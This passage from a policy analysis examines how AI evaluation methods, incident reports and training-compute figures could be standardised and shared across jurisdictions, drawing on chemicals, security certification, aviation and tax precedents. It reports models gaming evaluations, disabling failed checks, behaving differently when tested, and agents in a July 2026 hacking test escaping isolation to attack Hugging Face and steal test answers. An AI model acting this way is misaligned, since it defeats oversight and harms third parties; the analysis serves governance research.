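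The guidance doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. These are among the most important questions for safety. The network has therefore agreed most fully on the easier part of the problem. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members plan to address agents next.

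The document sets out only a common method and doesn't commit members to accepting one another's results or to blocking a model that does badly. Evaluators who follow it can compare their findings, and those who use the same software can also run tests that others have added to it. The UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot already come with many tests. These shared tests are an indirect network effect, like the one that gave bank customers more cash machines. An evaluator in China who downloads Inspect also benefits, but as an adopter rather than an outsider.

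### What mutual recognition saves

Suppose that ten jurisdictions each require a developer to test a new model before selling it, and that a test campaign costs €1 million. Without mutual recognition, a developer that sells in all ten needs ten campaigns. If *k* of the jurisdictions accept one another's tests, a single campaign covers all *k*, and the developer needs one more for each of the others. The total is

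1 + (10 − *k*) = 11 − *k*.

It therefore needs nine campaigns if two jurisdictions recognise each other's tests, six if five do, and one if all ten do.

Every new member saves the developer €1 million. A developer based outside the group saves the same amount, as long as it can have its model tested inside. Joining therefore saves a state's developers exactly one campaign, however many others have joined. If the group has five members, joining reduces the number of campaigns they need from six to five. If it has nine, the number falls from two to one. In the model, *b* and *d* are equal, so the network effect cancels out.

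The result changes if the group accepts tests only of its members' developers. An outside developer then needs ten campaigns however large the group is, and joining a group of *n* saves *n* of them. The incentive to join rises with membership, but only because members refuse to accept tests of outside developers when they easily could. This is closer to market-access pressure than to a network effect.

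Regulators that run the tests themselves have a better reason to join. If 40 new models need testing each year, a regulator working alone has to test all 40. Two that divide the work test 20 each, and ten test four each. If the group keeps its reports confidential, a regulator outside it still has to test all 40, so membership has a network effect. If the group publishes its reports, an outsider can rely on them and test nothing, and each member has a reason to leave the work to the others.

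### Mutual Acceptance of Data for chemicals

Chemical regulators have long had an arrangement of this kind. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, if a laboratory in one participating country tests a chemical according to OECD guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, every other participating country must accept the data. The OECD lists seven non-member countries as full participants: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

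According to the OECD, a non-member country first joins provisionally and must accept other participants' data while it sets up a programme to inspect its own laboratories. Once the OECD has successfully evaluated that programme, the country becomes a full participant and the others must accept its data too. This protects the others from unreliable data, and it makes the compliance cost highest at the start.

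OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that its chemicals work saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year, after costs of about €8 million. Nearly all of this comes from avoiding repeated tests. Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the savings, although companies introduce only 11 new ones a year, because testing each costs €21.5 million. The OECD assumed that companies sell a pesticide in 3.5 regions on average and that, without the system, each further region would reject 35% of the data:

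11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million.

The 35% comes from a survey of industry, which benefits from the system, but the OECD considers the figure conservative. The AI example may therefore overstate the savings. If jurisdictions rejected only 35% of one another's test data, a developer selling in all ten would need the equivalent of 4.15 campaigns (1 + 9 × 0.35) without mutual recognition, rather than ten.

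Governments accept the data under this system, but each assesses the chemical for itself. A state can therefore join without adopting anyone else's view of how much risk is acceptable. That would suit AI regulators, who disagree about risk at least as much as chemical regulators do.

The stability of what is being tested is harder to copy. A pesticide's toxicity stays the same, but a developer can update a model every few weeks. Even an unchanged model may perform differently depending on which company runs it. A certificate for a model would therefore have to specify the version and settings, and might soon be out of date.

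### Common Criteria for security products

The Common Criteria arrangement is closer to AI because it covers the security of computer products. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria*, a developer pays an accredited laboratory to test a product, and all the member countries recognise the resulting certificate.

Common Criteria's *News and Events* records 28 participants in June 2017 and 36 in August 2025. All eight new participants joined as "consumers", which accept certificates without issuing any. The number of countries issuing certificates was 18 in both January 2019 and March 2023. The UK stopped issuing them in 2019, partly because few British customers or developers wanted them, and New Zealand stopped in 2021. Both still accept other countries' certificates.

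This would be expected if accepting certificates is cheap but running a certification scheme is expensive. The growth in membership is therefore weak evidence that countries gain more as others join. The arrangement survives partly because developers pay for the testing, so an issuing country doesn't bear the whole cost of a service that benefits others. An AI agreement that relied on a few government institutes to test everyone's models for free would be more fragile.

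Mutual recognition is also limited to fairly shallow tests. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, it covers products that meet a specification developed jointly for their type, and otherwise only the two lowest levels of assurance. Members treat a certificate for a higher level as if it were for level 2.

A certificate also does not remove distrust between countries. The Canadian centre advises buyers to consider a supplier's reputation and country of origin as well. The certificates are valid for five years, which would be far too long for an AI model.

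### Would shared tests be worse tests?

Many of the tests states might share are not yet reliable. The network's best-practice document warns that models sometimes score well by cheating, such as by searching for the answers online or disabling a check they have failed. Models may also behave differently when a prompt suggests they are being tested, and they can do this without mentioning it, so a safe result might mean only that the model recognised the test.

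Sharing methods helps with some of these problems. Singapore's institute found the faults in its mathematics test because two others had run the same one. Comparison is much less useful when a model recognises every version of a test, since all the institutes would be misled in the same way. This risk is a strong argument against setting a binding pass mark or promising to accept results for years ahead, but a weaker one against common methods, because evaluators who keep the same kinds of records can more easily find out what went wrong.

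Mutual recognition of test results increases the reward for gaming a test as well as the reward for passing it honestly. Suppose that it costs a developer €3 million to tune a model to pass a test without making it any safer, and that access to each jurisdiction is worth €1 million. Gaming the test would lose money if only one jurisdiction accepted the result, but would be profitable if more than three did.

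Evaluators can reduce the danger by keeping the questions private, but this makes their results harder for others to repeat. A reasonable compromise is to publish the procedure and scoring rules, and to draw new questions for each model from a confidential pool.

If everyone relies on the same test, everyone misses the dangers it fails to detect. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" and argues that some duplication is valuable in a young field. Suppose a test misses one dangerous model in five. Ten jurisdictions relying on it would all miss the same model. Two independent tests with the same failure rate would both miss only one in 25. The ten jurisdictions could require two different tests and recognise one another's results, so a developer would need only two testing campaigns instead of ten.

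Tests that share methods are hard to make independent. Two institutes that used the same AI judge could both approve a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful advice. They would need different judges and questions, and preferably different staff, which would reduce the savings from sharing methods.

Finally, governments will not share everything. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information, and the techniques that bring out a model's most dangerous abilities could help an attacker do the same. An institute could share its conclusion without the questions, but other governments would have to trust it. Close allies might, but rivals probably would not, and agreement between rivals would be most valuable on the risks these tests cover.

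### What institutes should share

Thurnherr proposes sorting information by how much damage a leak could do and whether it includes companies' secrets:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share with the whole network by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, research agendas, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, forecasts, evaluation results after a model's release |
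| Don't share by default, except perhaps with a trusted ally | Evaluation results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights |

The British and American institutes depend on companies' goodwill for much of their access to models, and companies might stop cooperating if the institutes passed on too much information. On the other hand, Thurnherr argues, a shared view of what counts as a good evaluation would spare developers conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules.

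Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible. According to UK AISI's summary of the Canadian paper, evaluators should explain the purpose and method of every test but withhold sensitive details, such as questions about chemical weapons or ways of defeating safeguards.

According to both proposals, methods are the easiest thing to share. But mutual recognition before a model's release would require institutes to exchange results by then, and Thurnherr would keep those results from most of the network. Sharing more methods would not change that. States could begin mutual recognition with models that are already public, because their results are less sensitive and mistakes are easier to correct, but a dangerous model may already be in use by then.

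### Portable compliance records

A less ambitious approach is to standardise compliance paperwork and let each government keep its own rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, which lets systems work together, from regulatory interoperability, which is deliberate overlap between countries' rules. A compliance record that can be used in several countries offers some of both.

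Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, propose a machine-readable file that would accompany an AI system across borders. It would list the system's purpose, known limitations, training data sources, energy use, and scores on measures of bias. It would also show how the system fits into each jurisdiction's legal categories. For example, regulators in two countries could read the same bias score and apply different limits to it.

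The record would have a network effect, like an agent credential that many online shops accept. It would save developers more work as more regulators accepted it, and wider use by developers would give regulators more reason to accept it. But it would save only paperwork, and a developer would still have to repeat a test if a regulator didn't trust the original result.

The format would also spread false information as efficiently as true information. Wasi and colleagues note that a digital signature can show that nobody has altered a figure since the developer signed it, but not that the developer tested the system fairly. They suggest that independent auditors repeat the evaluations on the same data, and that certifiers withdraw a certificate when a system performs worse in use than its record indicates. Both measures cost money, and a developer with flattering figures has little reason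 to want either.

Wasi and colleagues expect large buyers to drive much of the record's adoption. They cite the precedent of the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. It became common after a US executive order and later purchasing rules required government suppliers to provide it. Those suppliers adopted it to keep the government as a customer, whether or not other firms used it.

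## Common formats for reporting AI incidents

An incident report describes what happened when something went wrong with an AI system, whereas a portable compliance record describes the system beforehand. A common format makes incident reports easier to compare and combine, while a duty to file them makes developers reveal things they might prefer to hide. A government can introduce either standard without the other. The adopters are mainly AI developers, though states also have to decide whether to share the reports they receive.

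### What a common format contains

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could hack, with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They got onto the Internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), a Mission Local article, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board used to communicate and 700 joined the attack. They were trying to steal the answers to the test.

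The OECD has published a form that could record such an event. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. Here are possible answers to some of them for the July attack:

| Field | Mandatory? | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Yes | Agents in a hacking test broke into another company's servers |
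| How the AI system relates to the incident | Yes | Direct cause |
| Who is submitting the report | Yes | An employee of the developer |
| Severity | Yes | Incident, or serious incident |
| Type of harm | Yes | Economic or property |
| Date of first known occurrence | No | July 2026 |
| Name and version of the system | No | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model |
| Developer or deployer | No | OpenAI |
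| Link to the interaction of several AI systems | No | Yes, hundreds of agents worked together |
| Highest level of autonomy | No | High, with no human in the loop |
| Steps to reproduce the incident | No | Withheld, because attackers could use them |

The other two mandatory fields are a title and supporting material. Several fields offer a fixed list of answers, which makes reports easy to count and compare. Severity, for example, runs from "hazard" to "disaster". A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm, so the form also covers near misses.

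The date, the country, the system's name and the developer are optional. This makes sense for a form that anyone can submit, since a member of the public may not know which model caused the incident. But without these details, two agencies that combined their reports might count the same incident twice. The OECD allows others to make more fields mandatory, but if every country chose different ones, they would still have few mandatory fields in common.

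Existing formats have little in common. The OECD compared four sources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, and found 88 different criteria, only ten of which appeared in at least three sources. Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a format before they build their reporting systems, because changing them afterwards would be costly. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argues that consistent records would help analysts spot trends and weaknesses.

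Language models have made a common format less urgent, because they can turn a report written in ordinary prose into almost any format. But they can't fill in facts that nobody recorded, such as the model version. The most useful part of a common format is therefore probably its list of facts to collect, rather than its layout.

### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply, adds specific deadlines. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems.

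California's law is SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and New York's is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). New York's governor signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

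| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| **Reportable events** | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of a model's weights; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Same as California |
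| **Deadline** | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred |
| **Recipient** | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Both American laws also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

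Jonathan Snow of California's emergency services office told a hearing in August that the July attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. New York's RAISE Act has a much shorter deadline but the same definition, so it probably would not have covered the attack either. The European code fits the attack better, since it calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. But the EU's rules mainly concern models on the European market, and one of the models in the test was unreleased.

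The public learned of the attack without any of these laws. Arnold and Llerena report that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. They argue that the incident shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

California and New York already have a roughly common format. Both ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, so a developer could send much the same report to both. Each state may also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, though New York would still ask for a copy. These arrangements save some paperwork, but a developer with one reportable incident in ten years would save very little by filing one form instead of three.

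The duty to report costs more, and both states enforce it with fines. A large developer that fails to report in New York faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November. These penalties would hardly be needed if developers gained from filing.

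### What ten developers can learn from one another

Developers could gain a great deal from reading one another's reports. Suppose each of ten developers has a 10% chance each year of seeing a particular rare failure, such as a model that switches off its own monitoring. A developer working alone learns of the failure with a probability of 10%. If all ten share what they see, each learns of it unless all ten miss it, so the probability is

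1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The figure is 19% with two developers, 41% with five, and 88% with twenty. A pool therefore becomes more useful as it grows, but each new member adds less than the one before. The second adds 9 percentage points and the tenth adds just under 4.

A pool limited to developers covered by California's law might have started very small. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) reports that in January only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained models with enough computing power to be covered.

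The 65% also assumes that every member reports every failure it sees. If each of the other nine reported only half of them, a developer's chance of learning of the failure would fall to 43%. The calculation treats the developers' chances of seeing the failure as independent. If their models all failed at the same time, a developer would learn nothing new from the others, and if their models had nothing in common, it would learn only about failures that could never happen to its own. A pool is most useful when models share a weakness but only some developers run into the circumstances that expose it.

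### Who may read the reports

Suppose that an early warning of a failure is worth 100 to a developer, and that reporting the failure costs 200, mostly in lawsuits and bad publicity. Each developer has a 10% chance of seeing the failure in a given year, so a promise to report it costs an average of 20 a year.

If anyone may read the reports, a developer that reports nothing still has a 65% chance of learning of the failure from the other nine. Reporting would cost it 20 a year and bring it no benefit. In the model, outsiders also get the full benefit, so *b* and *d* are equal and there is no tipping point.

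If only members may read the reports, an outsider's chance falls back to 10%. Joining nine others is then worth 55 a year, or 35 after the cost of reporting. The tipping point is low, at three other members. Joining three others is worth 24, which is more than the cost of 20, while joining two is worth only about 17.

However, restricting access gives developers a reason to join, but not to report. A member that has seen a failure already knows about it, so reporting it would cost 200 and bring no further benefit. If the other members found out and expelled it, it would lose 35 a year, and those losses would take nearly six years to exceed the 200 it saved. A members-only pool therefore needs some way to detect concealment, and preferably a penalty larger than expulsion.

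*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, a firm that receives information from others can reach the same level of security at a lower cost, so sharing benefits every firm. But each firm does even better if it receives information and gives none. Without a reward for contributing, firms in the model break their agreements to share and spend too little on security.

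They also found that firms that share spend less on their own security, and that overall security can rise or fall as a result. AI developers in a pool might similarly look less hard for failures. In the example, if this cut each developer's chance of seeing the failure from 10% to 5%, there would still be a 40% chance that all ten would learn of it. The pool would stop making them better off only if each developer's chance fell to about 1%. This is reassuring about rare failures that several developers could find, but not about a failure that only one developer is in a position to see.

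Sharing reports only among members also leaves other people exposed. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. If developers had known of a similar earlier attack but told only one another, a company like Hugging Face might have had no warning. Making every report public is also dangerous, because a detailed account of how agents escaped could help someone repeat the attack. A pool could release a warning with the technical details removed, but even that would give outsiders some of the benefit without joining.

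California and New York have chosen a third arrangement, in which only governments read the reports. Both states exempt the reports from public-records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) emphasises. California may pass reports to its own agencies and the federal government, and New York may pass them to other government bodies. Neither law gives other developers access. Each state will produce only an annual summary without names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Developers therefore learn almost nothing from each other's reports, and the network effect among firms is close to zero.

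Sharing could work better among states. Narayan proposes that New York send confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. A state with its own reporting law could offer its reports in exchange. But a state without one could receive the same warnings, and its legislature might then see less reason to pass a law. States that collect reports could share them only with each other, but they would be withholding safety information from people who had no part in the decision.

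### How two older systems get people to contribute

Security researchers face much the same problem with flaws in software. Before 1999, different security tools and databases often used different names for the same flaw, so an administrator couldn't easily tell whether two warnings were about the same one. MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, then started the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known flaw a single identifier. Each record also names the affected product, describes the flaw and links to a public source. The list grew by more than 40,000 records in 2024, and several hundred organisations, many of them software companies, can now assign identifiers.

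The identifiers have a clear network effect. They become more useful to makers of security scanners as more companies use them in their warnings, and more useful to those companies as more scanners recognise them. The network effect explains why people use the format, but not why they disclose flaws on a free public list.

People contribute mainly because it benefits them. Researchers get public credit for their discoveries. A software company often can't keep a flaw secret, because an outsider has found it and may publish it. If the company issues the record itself, it can describe the flaw in its own words and announce it alongside a fix. It also has to tell customers about the flaw if it wants them to install the fix.

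Funding is a weaker point of the CVE list. In April 2025, MITRE's government contract to run it came within a day of expiring before the US cybersecurity agency extended it. Thousands of companies rely on CVE, but because it is free to use, each can leave others to pay for it.

Aviation has had to deal with mistakes that outsiders would never discover. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines.

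The US aviation regulator responded by setting up a confidential system for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before it adds a report to a public database. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the regulator generally waives the punishment, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. Pilots, controllers and others have filed more than two million reports.

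A pilot's main reward for filing a report is protection from punishment, which would be worth just as much if nobody else filed one. In the model, this protection adds to *a*, the value of adopting a standard alone. The pool of reports has a network effect for its readers, but pilots have a reason to contribute without it.

A 2014 European Union regulation lists the kinds of aviation event that pilots, engineers and controllers must report within 72 hours. National authorities send these reports to a central database in a common format. The regulation also bars employers from punishing people for honest mistakes they report, but it doesn't protect deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. Airlines and manufacturers can ask for information relevant to their own work, while the public has much less access.

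Different AI failures probably call for different reporting systems. Outsiders can test a released model and publish its weaknesses, so a public list like CVE could work for those weaknesses. A failure inside a laboratory is more like a pilot's near miss, because the only people who know about it may be those with something to lose by reporting it. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports and using a standard set of contents for all three.

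### Who reports AI incidents now

Most public records of AI incidents come from the press rather than developers. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, relies largely on news stories that people submit and editors check. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find incidents in news reports and lists hundreds a month. The totals differ so much because the two databases collect and group stories differently, so neither measures how often AI systems fail.

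News reports also favour failures that the public can see, such as a fake video or a driverless car crash. A model that deceived its developer during a test would appear in the news only if somebody chose to reveal it. Even for visible harms such as scams and fake images, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that systematic data on frequency and severity are limited. The number of recorded incidents may therefore rise because more journalists are writing about AI, rather than because AI has become more dangerous.

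The new laws will add reports from developers, but perhaps not many. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident to include events that could have caused harm. The California and New York laws leave out most of these near misses, though reports of near misses have been among the most useful in aviation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, concludes that the state will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

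Developers have good reason to fear the consequences of reporting an incident. In November, CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general had sued OpenAI, blaming a lack of safeguards for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have been sued even if it had stayed silent, because Hugging Face had already made the breach public. But a developer whose failure had no outside victim might well decide to say nothing.

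Withholding reports from the public does little to reduce this fear if prosecutors can still get them. New York's law directs the office that receives the reports to consider passing them to the attorney general, who can bring a case against the developer. Neither state offers protection close to what American pilots get.

New York's governor offered a smaller concession. According to her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer may explain the limits of what it knows when someone else has modified its model. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe the concession as an attempt to "dampen the sting of liability", but it doesn't help a developer whose own test went wrong.

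OpenAI's response to the attack suggests that developers may accept a duty if it also binds their competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to do this because it would prefer everyone reporting to nobody reporting. It might also hope that stricter rules would burden smaller rivals more.

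Giving companies the same immunity as pilots would be hard to justify. A pilot who makes a mistake is usually on the aircraft, whereas a developer can profit from risking other people's safety and could file a report simply to avoid a fine. A narrower rule could bar authorities from using the report as evidence but let them use anything they found independently. Developers would then lose less by reporting, and the people they harmed could still sue.

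## Reporting the computing power used in training

Governments can learn about a powerful model before it exists by requiring its developer to report how much computing power the training will use, whereas incident reports inform them only after something has gone wrong. This reporting again involves two standards, a common way of counting computing power and a duty to disclose the result. The adopters are mainly developers, though states would be adopters too if they agreed to exchange the reports they receive.

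### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using text divided into tokens. For many language models, a good estimate is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 150 billion (1.5 × 10¹¹) parameters and 10 trillion (10¹³) training tokens therefore needs

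6 × 1.5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of theirs, so counting every parameter would greatly overstate the computing power used in training.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers can also calculate the computing power used from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's top speed and the average share of that speed achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip has a top speed of just under 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running at half that speed, 10,000 H100s would train the example model in three weeks.

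### What developers must disclose

Regulators use compute thresholds to decide which developers to supervise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Its compute estimate and how it made the estimate | The European Commission |
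| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Its safety framework, transparency reports and risk assessments | The public and the state's emergency services office |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Its training activities, security measures and safety test results | The federal government |

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that New York uses the same compute threshold as California. Most of California's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). AGORA's summary of the California law lists no duty to report a compute figure, so California's threshold mainly determines who must follow the other rules.

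The EU rule is much closer to a reporting standard. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run starts. They report the figure to two significant digits. A developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence.

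The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

President Trump rescinded the US order on his first day back in office. The order had also required cloud companies with very large computing clusters to file reports, so officials could have compared a developer's report with one from the company that owned the machines.

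### Why developers need a common counting rule

Suppose the developer of the example model gives it further training that takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If only the original training counts, the total stays at 9 × 10²⁴ and the developer has nothing to report to the EU. If the later training counts too, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's reporting threshold.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the later training counts. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

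| Developers count | Developers need not count |
|---|---|
| The original training run | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training models whose parameters they merge into the new one | Training a larger "parent" model that the new one learns from |

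The exception for parent models could matter a great deal because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model may gain much of the large one's ability while its official total stays below the threshold.

California also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The two regimes would therefore probably treat the example the same way but could still differ over synthetic data.

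The EU's result also depends on who does the later training. A firm that modifies another company's model normally takes on the legal duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A second firm that used 3 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the example model would have used exactly a third, so it normally would not take on those duties.

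Even a shared rule leaves some uncertainty. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations might have used between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵.

A recent disclosure shows how confusing a computing figure can be without a rule for what to count. In December 2026 Anthropic announced that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company then had to clarify that this included later training. Vladimir Nesov replied that it was still unclear what kind of operations Anthropic meant. Chips can perform low-precision operations much faster than high-precision ones, but the EU counts both equally.

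A common counting rule makes reports easier to compare, but this mostly helps regulators and researchers. A developer has to keep records of its training anyway, and applying one formula instead of three saves it a few days' work at most. That saving depends on regulators replacing several rules with one, not on what other developers do, so the network effect among developers is very small.

States have more to gain, and they can share a counting rule without agreeing on a threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a set amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of a thousand. Governments that chose different limits could still use the same reports.

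### What developers gain from disclosure

Confidential compute reports, like confidential incident reports, teach a developer nothing about its rivals, so they create no network effect among developers.

The compliance cost also goes beyond paperwork, because a developer above the EU threshold must evaluate its model for systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer whose estimate is close to the threshold therefore has a strong reason to choose assumptions that keep the total down.

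Developers could read others' figures without publishing their own, but some have published anyway. In November 2026, OpenAI released a chart of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan (2026) responded "in kind" with Anthropic's chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Anthropic could already read OpenAI's chart, so it didn't need to publish its own to get the information, even though the exchange looks like reciprocity. It may have hoped to encourage further disclosures, or to influence OpenAI's proposal that laboratories use the measure to pace their progress. Anthropic's statement about compute also revealed fairly little, since it gave an upper limit for most models rather than a figure for each. Selective disclosure by two rivals is weak evidence that a whole industry would disclose everything.

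### What states gain from exchanging reports

States could agree to share reports of the computing power used in training only with other states that report. Each member would then get information that outsiders don't, and more of it as more states joined. Developers reporting to a regulator don't get this benefit.

But which states take part matters more than how many. Suppose that two of ten states host all the large AI developers. Reports from each of these two are worth 10 to every other member, reports from the other eight are worth nothing, and taking part costs each member 8. If only the eight join, each loses 8. If all ten join, the two leading states gain 2 each and the other eight gain 12 each. The exchange therefore depends on the two leading states, and neither gains by joining unless the other joins too.

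It would also be fragile. If each leading state could already learn 3 of the 10 through spying or published research, it would lose 1 by joining. The EU can use its own law to learn about foreign developers without an exchange, because its rules apply to any company that places a model on the European market. An exchange would be most useful for models that developers or armies keep to themselves, but states would be least willing to discuss those models.

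An international body might eventually run such an exchange. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, support creating an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU backs the idea, but the US, where most of the leading developers are based, opposes international regulation.

### How countries came to exchange tax information

The OECD's Common Reporting Standard, published in 2014, is the best-known example of states exchanging confidential reports on a large scale. Banks identify customers who live abroad and report their balances, interest and dividends to the local tax authority. Once a year, that authority sends the information to the countries where the customers live. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

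The standard has a network effect for a country whose residents hide money abroad. Each new member sends that country more information, which it generally can't get automatically without joining. Reciprocity therefore explains fairly well why countries like France and Germany wanted to take part.

It does not explain why tax havens joined. The Cayman Islands and Bermuda have no personal income tax, so they send information and ask for none in return. Their reason to stay out also grew stronger as membership grew, because people moving money out of the havens that joined would look for one that hadn't. For them, *d* was greater than *b*, which is the opposite of a network effect.

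Most of the havens probably joined because of sanctions. In 2010 the United States passed FATCA, a law that imposes a 30% tax on many American payments to foreign banks that don't report their American customers. The political scientist Lukas Hakelberg argues that this threat ended decades of resistance by Austria and Luxembourg. Once they had agreed to give the United States this information, an EU rule entitled other member states to ask for the same. In 2017 the EU also began publishing a blacklist of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, and a jurisdiction can be listed for refusing automatic exchange.

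The United States has not joined the standard. Instead, it collects information under its own law and gives its partners less in return. In a 2020 study, Casi, Spengel and Stage estimated that the standard reduced deposits held in tax havens by residents of other countries by 11.5%, and found signs that some of the money had moved to the United States. A state powerful enough to threaten others can therefore get much of the benefit of an exchange without joining it.

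A similar threat is available for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests supplying the newest AI chips only to participants in a regulatory scheme that includes compute reporting. This would be market-access pressure but, like the chip controls that Trager and colleagues propose, it would do little to make the United States join, since American companies design most of the chips.

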